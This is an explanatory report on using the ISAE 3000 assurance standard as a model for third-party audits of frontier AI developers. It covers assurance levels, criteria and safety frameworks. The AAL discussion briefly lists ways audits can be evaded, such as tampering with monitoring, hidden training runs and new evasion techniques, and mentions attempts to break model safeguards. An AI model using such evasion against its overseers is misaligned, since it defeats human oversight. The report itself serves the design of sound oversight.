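# ISAE 3000 assurance engagements as a template for third-party AI auditing

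## The parts of an assurance engagement under ISAE 3000

ISAE 3000 (Revised) is an international standard for checking information other than a company's past financial results, such as a statement that a firm complied with a law or that its internal controls worked throughout a year. In such a check, which accountants call an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner gathers evidence and states a conclusion so that other people can have more confidence in the information. Since 2021, people who want outside audits of artificial intelligence (AI) have looked to this kind of work as a model. Some name ISAE 3000, while others borrow its concepts and credit accounting in general.

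### Scope and history

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which sets standards for accountants worldwide, writes ISAE 3000. A separate Public Interest Oversight Board oversees the process. According to the revision project page, *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, the IAASB agreed in March 2009 to revise an older ISAE 3000, approved a draft for public comment in April 2011 and approved the new text in September 2013. The new text applies to assurance reports dated on or after 15 December 2015.

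The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers all assurance engagements except audits and reviews of historical financial information, which have their own IAASB standards. It also excludes services that can resemble assurance, such as consulting, preparing tax returns, testifying in court on accounting matters, and agreed-upon procedures, in which the practitioner carries out listed steps and reports the findings without drawing a conclusion.

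According to the IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a new standard, ISSA 5000, will replace ISAE 3000 for assurance on sustainability information for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The IAASB (2025) confirmed in a fact sheet on the new standard that ISAE 3000 remains in use for other subject matter. A developer's statement about how it tests AI models would presumably stay under ISAE 3000, unless the developer published it as sustainability information.

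Later amendments have mostly followed changes in related rules. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants (2022), which adopts the standard for Malaysia, lists changes made after revisions to the auditing standard on laws and regulations and to the accountants' international code of ethics. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2026) explains the newest addition, paragraph 52A, which bars a practitioner from using an expert's work after concluding that the expert lacks the necessary competence, capabilities or objectivity. It applies to engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Few accountants can judge a test of a language model unaided, so an accounting firm that checks an AI developer will probably rely on outside experts and will have to apply this rule to them.

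### The five elements and the parties

An assurance engagement is usually summarized as having five elements: a three-party relationship, an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient appropriate evidence, and a written report. This list comes from the International Framework for Assurance Engagements, not from ISAE 3000's own paragraphs. The IAASB issued the two texts in the same document in 2013, but they are now in different volumes of its *2025 Handbook of International Quality Management, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance* (2025).

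Suppose an AI developer releases 20 models in one year. The next January it publishes a statement: "We tested each of our 20 model releases for dangerous capabilities, and a named officer approved each one, before release." Dangerous capabilities here include giving useful help to someone building a biological weapon. The developer's board hires an outside firm to check the statement, and a regulator and several business customers expect to rely on the firm's report.

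| Part | Meaning | In the 20-release example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | The party responsible for the thing examined | The developer |
| Practitioner | The person or firm that carries out the engagement | The outside firm |
| Intended users | Those whom the practitioner expects to use the report | The regulator and the business customers |
| Engaging party | Whoever hires the practitioner | The developer's board |
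| Measurer or evaluator | Whoever applies the criteria to the subject matter | The developer's compliance staff |
| Underlying subject matter | The thing measured or evaluated | The developer's testing and approval of releases over the year |
| Subject matter information | The result of the measurement | The published statement |
| Criteria | The benchmarks for the measurement | Written release rules that define a release, a test and an approval, and require the test and the approval before release |
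| Evidence | What the practitioner relies on in reaching a conclusion | Test records, signed approvals, release logs, interviews |
| Conclusion | The practitioner's finding on the information, in a written report | The firm's signed report on whether the statement is free from material misstatement |

The subject matter is easy to confuse with the information about it. In a financial audit, the company's financial position is the subject matter and the financial statements are the information. In the example, the developer's conduct is the subject matter and the January statement is the information. The IAASB defines a misstatement as a difference between the information and what a proper measurement of the subject matter against the criteria would have shown. A misstatement can be intentional or unintentional, and can be an omission. It is material if it is large enough to affect the intended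 users' decisions.

Suppose the officer signed off on the fourteenth model two days after its release. The late signature is a failure of conduct, and the developer's claim that all 20 approvals came before release is a misstatement. If the developer had written that it followed its rules except for the fourteenth model, the statement would be honest, although the conduct would be just as bad.

The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015), a reprint of the IAASB's text, says that when a statement properly describes its own material misstatement, the practitioner must still give a qualified or adverse conclusion about the conduct itself. If the terms of the engagement tie the conclusion to the wording of the statement, the practitioner can give an unqualified conclusion, but must add a paragraph that directs readers to the admitted failure.

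Omissions are harder to catch. A practitioner could carefully examine all 20 release files and still not discover a twenty-first model that the developer left off the list. Finding it would require a record that the compliance staff did not compile for the purpose, such as server logs showing which models the developer was running.

The "three-party relationship" means that every engagement has at least a practitioner, a responsible party and intended users. The responsible party can be one of the users but not the only one. The engaging party may be the developer's management, a regulator, a legislature, the users themselves or someone else. In the example, as is common, the developer is both the responsible party and, through its compliance staff, the measurer. As measurer, it needs its own reasonable basis for the statement, so it cannot skip record-keeping and rely on an outside firm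 to check everything later.

The users and the responsible party can also belong to the same organisation. The IAASB's example is a supervisory board that wants assurance about information from the executive board. An AI developer's board could commission an engagement on the 20 releases for its own use, and the engagement could comply fully with ISAE 3000 even if nobody outside the company saw the report. A promise of "independent assurance" therefore doesn't specify who will be able to read the report.

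Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and it is ordinarily persuasive rather than conclusive. The practitioner must weigh evidence that contradicts the statement along with evidence that supports it. A practitioner may accept documents as genuine unless there is reason to think otherwise, so the firm in the example would not start by assuming the officer's signatures were forged. It would still have to decide what to do if a signed approval bore one date and the release log implied another. The practitioner must also request a written representation that the developer has handed over all the relevant information it knows of.

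The written report names the criteria, summarises the work and states whether the assurance is reasonable or limited. The practitioner gives an unmodified conclusion if the evidence supports the statement. One late approval might lead to a qualified conclusion that the statement is correct "except for" that release. If approvals were late throughout the year, an adverse conclusion would be more likely. If the developer had lost half its release logs, the practitioner might have to disclaim any conclusion or withdraw from the engagement.

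### Accepting an engagement

Before accepting the work, the practitioner must decide whether it can be an assurance engagement. The IAASB's preconditions largely match the five elements. The parties' roles must be suitable, and the subject matter must be identifiable and consistently measurable. The criteria must be suitable and available to the intended users. The practitioner must expect to obtain the evidence to support a conclusion and to give that conclusion in a written report, and the engagement must have a rational purpose. Separately, the practitioner must be satisfied that the team is competent and have no reason to believe it will breach ethical requirements, including independence.

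The engagement in the 20-release case could fail these conditions. If the developer keeps its release rules secret, the regulator and the customers cannot tell what "tested" meant, and the engagement fails the condition on availability unless the statement or the report sets out the rules. If the developer refuses access to its release logs, and the practitioner believes this will lead to a disclaimer, the practitioner must decline the engagement. A law can require the practitioner to accept it anyway, but the report must not then refer to ISAE 3000.

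To judge whether an engagement has a rational purpose, the practitioner should consider who chose the criteria, how much room for bias they leave, and whether the engaging party wants to associate the practitioner's name with the subject inappropriately. An AI developer would raise that last concern if it wanted a respected firm's name next to the word "safe" when the firm had only checked signatures.

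A practitioner can sometimes take on part of an engagement when the whole is not feasible. If nobody can supply a workable definition of a test for dangerous capabilities, the practitioner could still assess the approvals alone, for which "signed before release" is clear enough, and might need to explain in the report that it leaves the testing out. This rule is sensible for practitioners but could mislead hurried readers, because the part of the statement that is easiest to check is not the part that most people care about. The IAASB does tell practitioners to consider whether a partial engagement is likely to meet the users' needs.

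### Attestation and direct engagements

In the example so far, the developer measures and the outside firm checks the result, which the IAASB calls an attestation engagement. In a direct engagement, the practitioner measures the subject matter against the criteria and also gathers the evidence to support that measurement. If the example were a direct engagement, there would be no January statement. The outside firm would apply the release rules to each of the year's releases itself and report how many met them.

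ISAE 3000 covers attestation engagements much more fully than direct engagements. By the IAASB's account, the board concluded in April 2013 that covering both in one standard made the document very complex, and that the draft might not adequately serve practitioners carrying out direct engagements. It decided to concentrate on attestation. Practitioners may still use the standard for direct engagements, "adapted and supplemented as necessary", but they have to work out the adaptation themselves.

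AI developers already commission outside work that resembles both attestation and direct engagements. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of firms that develop the most advanced AI models, sorts third-party assessments by function. In "confirmation" work, the assessor examines how the developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions follow, by re-running tests, reviewing the methods or tracing the whole argument from evidence to safety claim. In "robustness" work, the assessor applies its own methods, including attempts to break through a model's safeguards. The Forum does not relate these functions to the two kinds of engagement, and it says it does not attempt a formal mapping to existing standards, so the comparison that follows is not the Forum's.

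Confirmation looks much like attestation, in that the developer has measured something and an outsider checks the measurement. A methodology review goes further than an attestation engagement normally would, because the assessor may object to the criteria themselves, for example by concluding that a biology quiz does not measure the ability to make a weapon. Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner should determine whether the criteria are suitable before starting the engagement.

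Robustness work is harder to classify. The Forum describes it as examining claims about a model's safety by different methods. If the developer has already made the claim, the work is still attestation, even though the assessor runs new tests rather than relying on the developer's records, because those tests are evidence for or against the developer's claim. Open-ended testing with no prior claim is closer to a direct engagement, but it usually lacks fixed criteria, which both kinds of engagement require.

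The Forum also has a category called "supplementation", in which outsiders contribute expertise or labor to the developer's own assessments. In ISAE 3000's terms, these people work for the measurer and are not practitioners, so their involvement gives outside readers no assurance, however good their work is.

Much of this activity ends in recommendations to the developer, and the IAASB typically classes work that serves only the client as consulting. Under its framework, a practitioner who reports on non-assurance work should not use the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately. This restriction applies to AI companies and their assessors only if they claim to follow ISAE 3000.

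### How AI assurance took over the template

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, brought the five elements into AI policy in December 2021 with *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*. The roadmap begins by distinguishing trust from trustworthiness. People may trust a system that does not deserve it and run risks they have not noticed, or distrust one that does and lose its benefits. CDEI's aim is "justified trust", where people trust a system that deserves it.

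CDEI describes two problems. Organisations need a reliable way to find out whether a system is trustworthy, which is an information problem. They also need to pass on what they find to people who cannot check it for themselves, which is a communication problem. The customers in the 20-release example face both, because they cannot see the developer's logs and most of them could not interpret the test results if they saw them. Criteria and evidence address the information problem, and the written conclusion addresses the communication problem, which probably explains why the accountants' list appealed to CDEI.

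CDEI introduces the list by crediting "the accounting profession", without naming a standard. Its wording is close to that of the IAASB's framework but looser in places. The "intended users" become the "assurance user", and the fifth element is a conclusion, without the requirement that it be in writing and in a form that fits the level of assurance. CDEI also presents the elements as common to many industries, from cyber security to product safety.

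CDEI departs further from the IAASB in what it counts as assurance. Its techniques range from impact assessments, which call for judgment about uncertain future harms, to formal verification, which uses mathematical proof and works only where people can state the requirement precisely. Bias audits, certification and performance testing fall in between. An organisation can carry out several of these entirely by itself. CDEI's example of an impact assessment is a questionnaire that Canadian government departments complete about their own systems. This may be useful, but it involves no practitioner, so in the IAASB's terms it produces information that someone else could later check.

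In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by contrast, Shea Brown of the audit firm BABL AI names ISAE 3000 and builds an argument on it (Brown, 2026). Brown worries that AI specialists are reinventing rules on independence, evidence and reporting that the assurance profession settled long ago. In Brown's view, the standard already supplies the structure, but the field still lacks agreed criteria for technical claims, guidance on applying audit concepts to systems whose outputs vary from run to run, and people trained in both assurance and AI.

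Brown's main evidence is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including their recommendation and moderation algorithms. Brown says the European Commission explicitly modelled the audit rules on ISAE 3000. The large accounting firms did well on procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a risk management process and followed its own policies. They struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because there were few criteria for this and each firm had to construct its own from the law.

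BABL AI sells AI audits and a certification for auditors, and it lobbied for the Commission's choice, so Brown has a commercial interest in the argument and in calling the result a success. Brown's account of the platform audits gives no figures and cites no individual audit reports. The admission that the technical side went badly is more believable than the rest of the account because it goes against that interest. It also fits the 20-release example, which is deliberately procedural. Platform auditors could already answer questions like whether an officer signed before a release, but not questions like whether any of the 20 models could help a novice build a weapon.

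The claim that the structure is complete deserves more doubt than Brown gives it. Checks on how a model behaves will often be direct engagements, since the developer may have made no precise claim or may have no measurement worth checking. Brown lists direct engagements among the options that already exist and need no reinvention, but the IAASB chose in 2013 not to develop them fully. Brown also asks how many model outputs make a sufficient sample, which is a question about evidence, one of the five elements, and not only about content. The structure seems ready for statements about what a developer did, but parts of it still need to be developed for statements about what a model can do.

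In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University present a prototype assurance procedure with four components. A responsibility matrix sets out who should do what at each stage of an AI system's life, and an interview protocol gives the assessor questions for each of those people. The assessor then grades the system against a "maturity matrix" of best practices, which covers both how the organisation built the system and how good the results were. The fourth component is a template for the final report, including recommendations for improvement.

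Kim and colleagues applied the prototype to a tool that tags business documents in a large private firm and to one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts with experience in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the method is sound, comprehensive, usable in quite different organisations, and able to pick up problems specific to each system. They found that assessors need room to adapt the procedure and that the timing of an assessment matters. The support is thin so far, as they largely acknowledge, because the team that designed the method also ran both trials, the experts judged how usable it seemed, and larger and longer studies have yet to be done.

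The prototype follows accounting less closely than it first appears to. When defining their terms, Kim and colleagues credit "business accounting" but no particular standard. They treat audits as backward-looking and punitive, and assurance as constructive work that continues throughout a system's development. The IAASB does not make this distinction. It defines an audit of financial statements as a type of assurance engagement, and both audits and other assurance engagements can examine processes or results.

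The maturity matrix could serve as criteria, and the interviews and technical records as evidence. The other elements fit less well. ISAE 3000 allows a practitioner to include recommendations only if the report clearly separates them from the conclusion, but here they are a central product. Kim and colleagues also count anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party, which, read literally, would include an employee from another department of the same company.

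## Reasonable assurance, limited assurance and agreed-upon procedures

ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited, because firms can do very different amounts of work. If two firms examine the same AI developer and both find nothing wrong, the one that did far more work gives readers much stronger grounds for confidence. A separate standard, ISRS 4400, covers agreed-upon procedures, which give no assurance.

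### Engagement risk

ISAE 3000 defines reasonable and limited assurance by engagement risk, the risk that the practitioner gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information contains a material misstatement. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces this risk to a level that is acceptably low in the circumstances and gives an opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts a greater risk, does less work, and reports whether anything in that work suggests a material misstatement.

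The IAASB divides engagement risk into three components. Inherent risk is the chance that the statement would contain an error if there were no controls, and it would be high if an AI developer released models in a hurry. Control risk is the chance that the developer's own checks fail to prevent or correct the error. Detection risk, the only component the practitioner directly influences, is the chance that the practitioner's procedures miss the error.

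The standard sets no percentage for either level, because the IAASB regards the amount of assurance as a matter of professional judgment that practitioners cannot ordinarily quantify. In the 20-release example, if exactly one file shows a late test and the firm opens five files at random, it has a 75% chance of missing the late one. But this figure assumes genuine records and a complete list. Nobody has a comparable figure for the chance that a manager altered a date or left a model off the list, so a claim of "95% assurance" would be largely guesswork.

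Limited assurance must still be "meaningful", that is, likely to raise the intended users' confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount. It can fall anywhere between that minimum and just below reasonable assurance, so two limited assurance reports can rest on very different amounts of work. Users need more assurance when a wrong conclusion would have worse consequences, and the IAASB accepts that in some cases only reasonable assurance will be meaningful. A statement about tests of whether an AI model helps people make biological weapons seems likely to be one of those cases.

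A firm giving limited assurance is less likely to find a material error than one giving reasonable assurance, but it must apply the same criteria and materiality. It cannot accept a vaguer definition of "test" or tolerate a larger error.

### What the practitioner must do at each level

| Stage | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the subject | Learn enough to identify where a material misstatement is likely, and consider how the developer prepared the statement | Learn enough to identify and assess the risks of material misstatement, and check the design and existence of relevant controls by more than interviews |
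| Responding to risk | Aim procedures at the likely problem areas | Design procedures that respond to the assessed risks |
| Testing controls | No specific requirement | Test whether controls worked if the practitioner expects to rely on them, or if other procedures cannot supply enough evidence |
| Following up a suspected misstatement | Do more work until it is clear that the matter is unlikely to be a material misstatement, or that it is one | Revise the risk assessment and the planned work when new evidence conflicts with the old |

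Suppose the developer's release software is meant to block a launch until someone files a test record. For limited assurance, the firm might ask staff how the block works, compare lists of test and release dates, and open a few files. For reasonable assurance, it would examine the block itself and find out who can override it. If the firm wanted to rely on the block, it would also test whether the block worked throughout the year. With only 20 releases, a firm could easily open every file at either level, so the main difference would be how far it investigated the process behind the files.

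A firm giving limited assurance must still follow up on problems it finds. If the list of dates shows one late test, the firm must investigate even if its budget is small. If it cannot settle the matter, it must qualify its conclusion, disclaim a conclusion or withdraw.

### Forms of conclusion

In a reasonable assurance engagement, the firm states a positive conclusion, such as "In our opinion, the developer complied with its release rules in all material respects." In a limited assurance engagement, the firm states that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest the contrary. How much assurance this gives depends on how thoroughly the firm looked, so the report's summary of the work must include a warning that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

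At either level of assurance, a material misstatement leads to a qualified conclusion, or to an adverse one if it is also pervasive, for example because it affects a substantial proportion of the information. Missing evidence leads to a disclaimer only if its possible effects are both material and pervasive, and a disclaimer is not a finding that the developer broke its rules.

### Agreed-upon procedures

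The IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020) applies to engagements whose terms the parties agreed on or after 1 January 2022. The practitioner and the engaging party, sometimes with other intended users, agree on the procedures, and readers draw their own conclusions from the findings.

The engaging party must acknowledge that the procedures suit the purpose of the engagement. The practitioner makes no representation on that point in the report, but must refuse the work if aware of facts showing that the procedures are inappropriate, such as that they were chosen to bias readers. If an AI developer's board hires the practitioner, the developer helps choose the procedures and also vouches for their adequacy. A regulator that wants different procedures would need to join the agreement or hire the practitioner itself.

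Findings must be objectively verifiable, so that different practitioners who perform the same procedure can expect equivalent results. "Compare the date on each test record with the release date" meets this condition, but "decide whether each test was thorough" does not. The IAASB warns against words that can be interpreted in different ways, such as "material" and "significant", and against using "test" or "evaluate" without details.

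In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner is not permitted to give a conclusion, because the agreed procedures are not designed to gather evidence for one and may omit steps it would need. In an assurance engagement, the practitioner decides what work is necessary and may have to add to it.

The accountants' international ethics code requires objectivity in agreed-upon procedures work but not independence, though a law or contract may require it. The report must state either that no independence requirements apply or that the practitioner complied with those that do, and it must name them. A reader told only that an "outside firm" checked an AI developer would not know whether any independence requirements applied.

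### The 20 releases in three reports

Suppose now that all 20 approvals came on time. The records date 19 tests before release, but they date the test of the fourteenth model two days after. The developer refuses to correct its January statement that it tested every model before release. The fourteenth was its most capable model of the year, and the firm judges the late test material. Leaving out the formal elements, the reasonable assurance report might read:

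> We inspected the test record, approval and release log for all 20 releases and tested the controls over those records. The developer tested the fourteenth model two days after release. In our opinion, except for that late test, the developer's statement is correct in all material respects under its release rules.

The limited assurance report might read:

> We interviewed compliance staff, compared lists of test and release dates, and inspected five files, including that of the fourteenth model. We did less work than reasonable assurance requires, so our assurance is substantially lower. The developer tested the fourteenth model two days after release. Except for that late test, nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the developer's statement is materially wrong under its release rules.

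The agreed-upon procedures report might read:

> The developer's board agreed to the procedure below and acknowledged that it suits the board's purpose. We make no representation about its suitability and give no opinion or assurance. No independence requirements apply to us in this engagement. For each of the 20 listed releases, we compared the date on the test record with the date in the release log. The test date is earlier for 19 releases and two days later for the fourteenth release listed.

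The last report resembles one of the IAASB's illustrations, in which a practitioner finds that 36 of 37 contracts went through competitive bidding. The practitioner describes the exception, a $65,000 contract, and reports management's explanation that there was an emergency, without judging whether this justified the exception.

Materiality applies only to the two assurance reports. The IAASB gives the example of an organisation that complied with nine provisions of a law and broke one. Whether it complied as a whole is a judgment that depends partly on how important the broken provision is. If the fourteenth model had been a minor update to a well-tested one, the firm might have judged the late test immaterial, given a clean opinion and not mentioned the test. The agreed-upon procedures report would have disclosed it either way. A reader can therefore learn more about a particular lapse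 from an agreed-upon procedures report than from a clean opinion, even though the former gives no assurance.

A reader may infer from the reasonable assurance report that the firm looked for material errors throughout the statement and believes there are no others. The limited assurance report supports a weaker inference because the firm searched less. If the firm had opened five random files and never compared the dates, it would probably have missed the late test and given a clean conclusion. The agreed-upon procedures report supports no inference beyond the 20 pairs of dates, not even that the list of releases was complete. A reader cannot learn from any of the three reports whether the tests were any good.

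A developer that learned of the late test halfway through an assurance engagement might want to switch to a less demanding form. ISAE 3000 prohibits the practitioner from agreeing to change the terms without a reasonable justification and from disregarding evidence already obtained.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a different scale for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) run from a short test of one system to continuous verification of a whole company.

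| Level and duration | Access | Methods | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: a few weeks to a few months | Inputs and outputs of several model versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Tests for dangerous capabilities; limited attempts to break safeguards; document review and key interviews | Capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic safeguard failures | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; concealment |
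| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Partial access to system internals; samples of logs; decision records; staff across several functions | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive attacks on safeguards; checking that the tested model is the one in use | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in sampled areas; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs |
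| AAL-3, high: several years | Full access to models, training data, computing records and relevant staff | Continuous monitoring; study of model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware supply chains |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs; physical sites; full access for several audit teams | Hardware verification; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

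Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year.

In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026. They suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but called both dates uncertain and conditional on significant investment. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) is consistent with their view of AAL-1, which it likens to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use.

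Later events give only a rough check on these estimates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Hiring an auditor could lead to a three-week test or to years of monitoring, so the agreement alone does not establish an assurance level. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so one that began in late December would not finish until 2027. AAL-2 may still have been feasible by mid-2026, since the estimate was about readiness and not about whether companies would pay for it. Miles Brundage explained in *The Launch of AVERI* that his nonprofit institute, AVERI, planned pilot audits but did not aim to become the auditor itself.

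Brundage and colleagues introduce their levels by pointing to limited and reasonable assurance in other industries, without naming ISAE 3000 there. Under ISAE 3000, the same statement can receive either level of assurance, and the levels differ in how confident the practitioner is in the conclusion. Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 also widens the access and extends the scope from mostly one system to the company's practices more broadly, so the two conclusions differ in what they cover as well as in how firm they are.

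This bundling guards against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, such as judging a whole company from a test of one model. A high AAL requires a broad examination, so readers are less likely to make this mistake with it than with an ISAE 3000 report on the 20 approvals alone. But the scale has no obvious place for a narrow claim that someone has checked very thoroughly, and ISAE 3000 handles such claims well.

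The sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that a three-week evaluation found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This sounds like limited assurance because it reports that nothing bad was found. To qualify under ISAE 3000, it would need criteria for "reliably" and "novel" that the intended users could see. The evaluator would also have to plan enough work to be meaningful, follow up any sign of a problem, and explain how the assurance fell short of reasonable assurance. AAL-1 auditors largely accept company representations without checking them, whereas the IAASB says written representations are not enough evidence on their own. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that work at this level would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

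The sentence would not pass as a finding under ISRS 4400 either, because "no evidence" interprets the results, and a team better at eliciting a model's abilities might reach a different answer. "The model completed 3 of 40 listed tasks, with five attempts at each" would come much closer. A repeat might still give two or four because model outputs vary, so the parties would need to agree in advance which results count as equivalent. As written, the conclusion is closest to limited assurance in form, but a reader cannot tell whether the work behind it would meet that standard.

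### Deliberate deception

Suppose a manager backdates the late test record by three days. A firm carrying out the agreed procedure would report that all 20 tests came before release, which would match the records even though one test came after. A firm giving limited assurance might never ask who can edit the records.

Reasonable assurance is more likely than limited assurance to uncover forged records, because the practitioner must understand the controls over the records and might compare the records with outside evidence, such as a cloud provider's log of when the test ran. At both levels, the practitioner must ask whether the developer knows of any intentional misstatement and must stay alert to signs of one. But a careful forger could still succeed, because the practitioner does not have to start by suspecting forgery.

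Brundage and colleagues likewise expect AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits to catch honest errors more often than fraud. They say that a very sceptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is meant for such a party, for example a government checking whether a rival country's companies are keeping to an agreement. They write in their summary that AAL-4 auditors can rule out materially significant deception, but in their detailed account, which is more believable, they allow for unanticipated evasion techniques. Since they considered AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote, outside audits will have to rely partly on developers' honesty for some time.

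### How long a conclusion lasts

A conclusion about the 20 releases does not go out of date, because it concerns what the developer did in a particular year. A reader who uses it to predict the next year's conduct takes a risk that the practitioner has not assessed. Under ISAE 3000, a conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period examined. The practitioner has no duty to perform further procedures after the date of the report, but must respond appropriately if a fact emerges later that might have changed the report.

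Conclusions about what an AI system can do may expire much faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that they can become misleading within days or weeks, because a developer may give a model a new tool, relax a filter or send some users to a different version. They propose stating the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and downgrading the conclusion automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitor the system's behaviour continuously.

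A public badge showing the current status could fit ISAE 3000 if it linked to a written report, since the IAASB allows symbols only alongside a written report. Deciding when to change the badge would be harder. Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus yet on how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new assessment. Software can detect that a developer has replaced a filter, but someone still has to judge whether the replacement is significant enough to require a new assessment.

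Monitoring the system for changes would also miss improvements in testing. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. As those methods improve, testers may find dangerous abilities in a model that has not changed since an auditor found none.

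## Suitable criteria and the review of AI safety frameworks

More work cannot make up for poor criteria in an assurance engagement. If two competent firms would interpret "adequate testing" differently, examining every file will not settle which of them is right. For AI, the most obvious source of criteria is the safety framework, a developer's own published policy for identifying and managing severe risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, lists twelve developers that have one in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

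### Five characteristics and a rule on availability

The IAASB requires criteria to have five characteristics. The table below applies them to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the safety framework that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted in July 2026. The policy does not mention ISAE 3000, so the comparison is this report's own.

| Characteristic | Meaning in ISAE 3000 | Anthropic's policy |
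|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The resulting information helps the intended users make decisions | Helpful to a customer who asks whether Anthropic keeps its promises, less so to one who asks whether its models are safe |
| Completeness | The information leaves out nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions | Covers catastrophic risks only, so a customer worried about other harms needs further criteria |
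| Reliability | Different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results | Good for "every 3-6 months", doubtful for "noteworthy changes and deviations" |
| Neutrality | The information is free from bias | Anthropic writes, interprets and amends the policy |
| Understandability | The intended users can understand the information | Good for deadlines, poor for technical thresholds |

Practitioners use professional judgment to decide how much each characteristic matters in a given engagement, but the IAASB does not accept vague descriptions of expectations as suitable criteria. If a practitioner discovers after accepting the engagement that the criteria are unsuitable, they must consider withdrawing. If they continue, they must issue a qualified or adverse conclusion, or disclaim a conclusion.

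The intended users must also have access to the criteria. Some criteria, such as how to measure time in hours, need no explanation. Safety frameworks mostly meet this requirement because developers publish them. But if Anthropic had an internal rule on which deviations count as "noteworthy", the intended users would need access to that rule too.

### Promises that are hard to check

If Anthropic confirms an employee's report that it broke the policy, and the breach involves a material safety risk, it promises to notify its board and "may provide public notice". A practitioner can check whether Anthropic notified the board, but Anthropic cannot break the second part of the promise, because "may" lets it choose whether to tell the public. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, object to a similar clause in an older version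 of the policy, under which Anthropic "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. They recommend stating the conditions that would trigger the consultation. A practitioner should at least separate promises that a developer can break from those it cannot, because counting them together could inflate the number of commitments met.

Numerical thresholds do not always lead to consistent judgments. One of Anthropic's thresholds requires extra safeguards if the company determines that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency, for a combined gain of 9×. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81×. But the baseline depends partly on the progress Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI, which nobody can observe.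 Two assurance firms with the same records could easily choose different baselines, though they could agree on whether and when Anthropic made a determination.

Developers can also revise their thresholds. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Between those changes, it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A review of the whole of 2026 would have to apply at least six versions of the policy, each to the period when it was in force. This would be tedious but feasible, because Anthropic dates the versions and logs the changes.

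A bigger problem arises when a developer relaxes a rule it has just broken. In 2024 Anthropic checked its own compliance and found that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of the policy allowed six months. Anthropic gave a reasonable explanation, that the shorter interval led to rushed and worse testing. Still, a reader who saw only a failed check one year and a passed check the next would probably think Anthropic had become more punctual.

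ISAE 3000 allows a developer to write its own criteria. Criteria are normally presumed suitable if a law prescribes them, or if a recognised expert body issues them after a transparent process and they are relevant to the users. This presumption does not cover a developer's own framework. Criteria designed for one engagement are unsuitable if they lead to a misleading report, and the IAASB considers it desirable for the users or the engaging party to confirm that such criteria suit the users' purposes. An engagement is also more likely to have a rational purpose if the users helped choose the criteria.

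According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, for example, the company aimed to become as good at defeating its own safeguards as all the outsiders it rewards for trying. It chose to judge success by an internal comparison, carried one out, and marked the goal complete in October 2026. Anthropic may well have met the goal. A practitioner could check the comparison, but would also have to ask whether it was a fair test.

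### The case for compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues explain how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its safety framework. They draw on general audit and assurance practice but do not name ISAE 3000. They prefer "review" to "audit" because "audit" tends to imply a legal obligation, a more formal process and a higher level of assurance.

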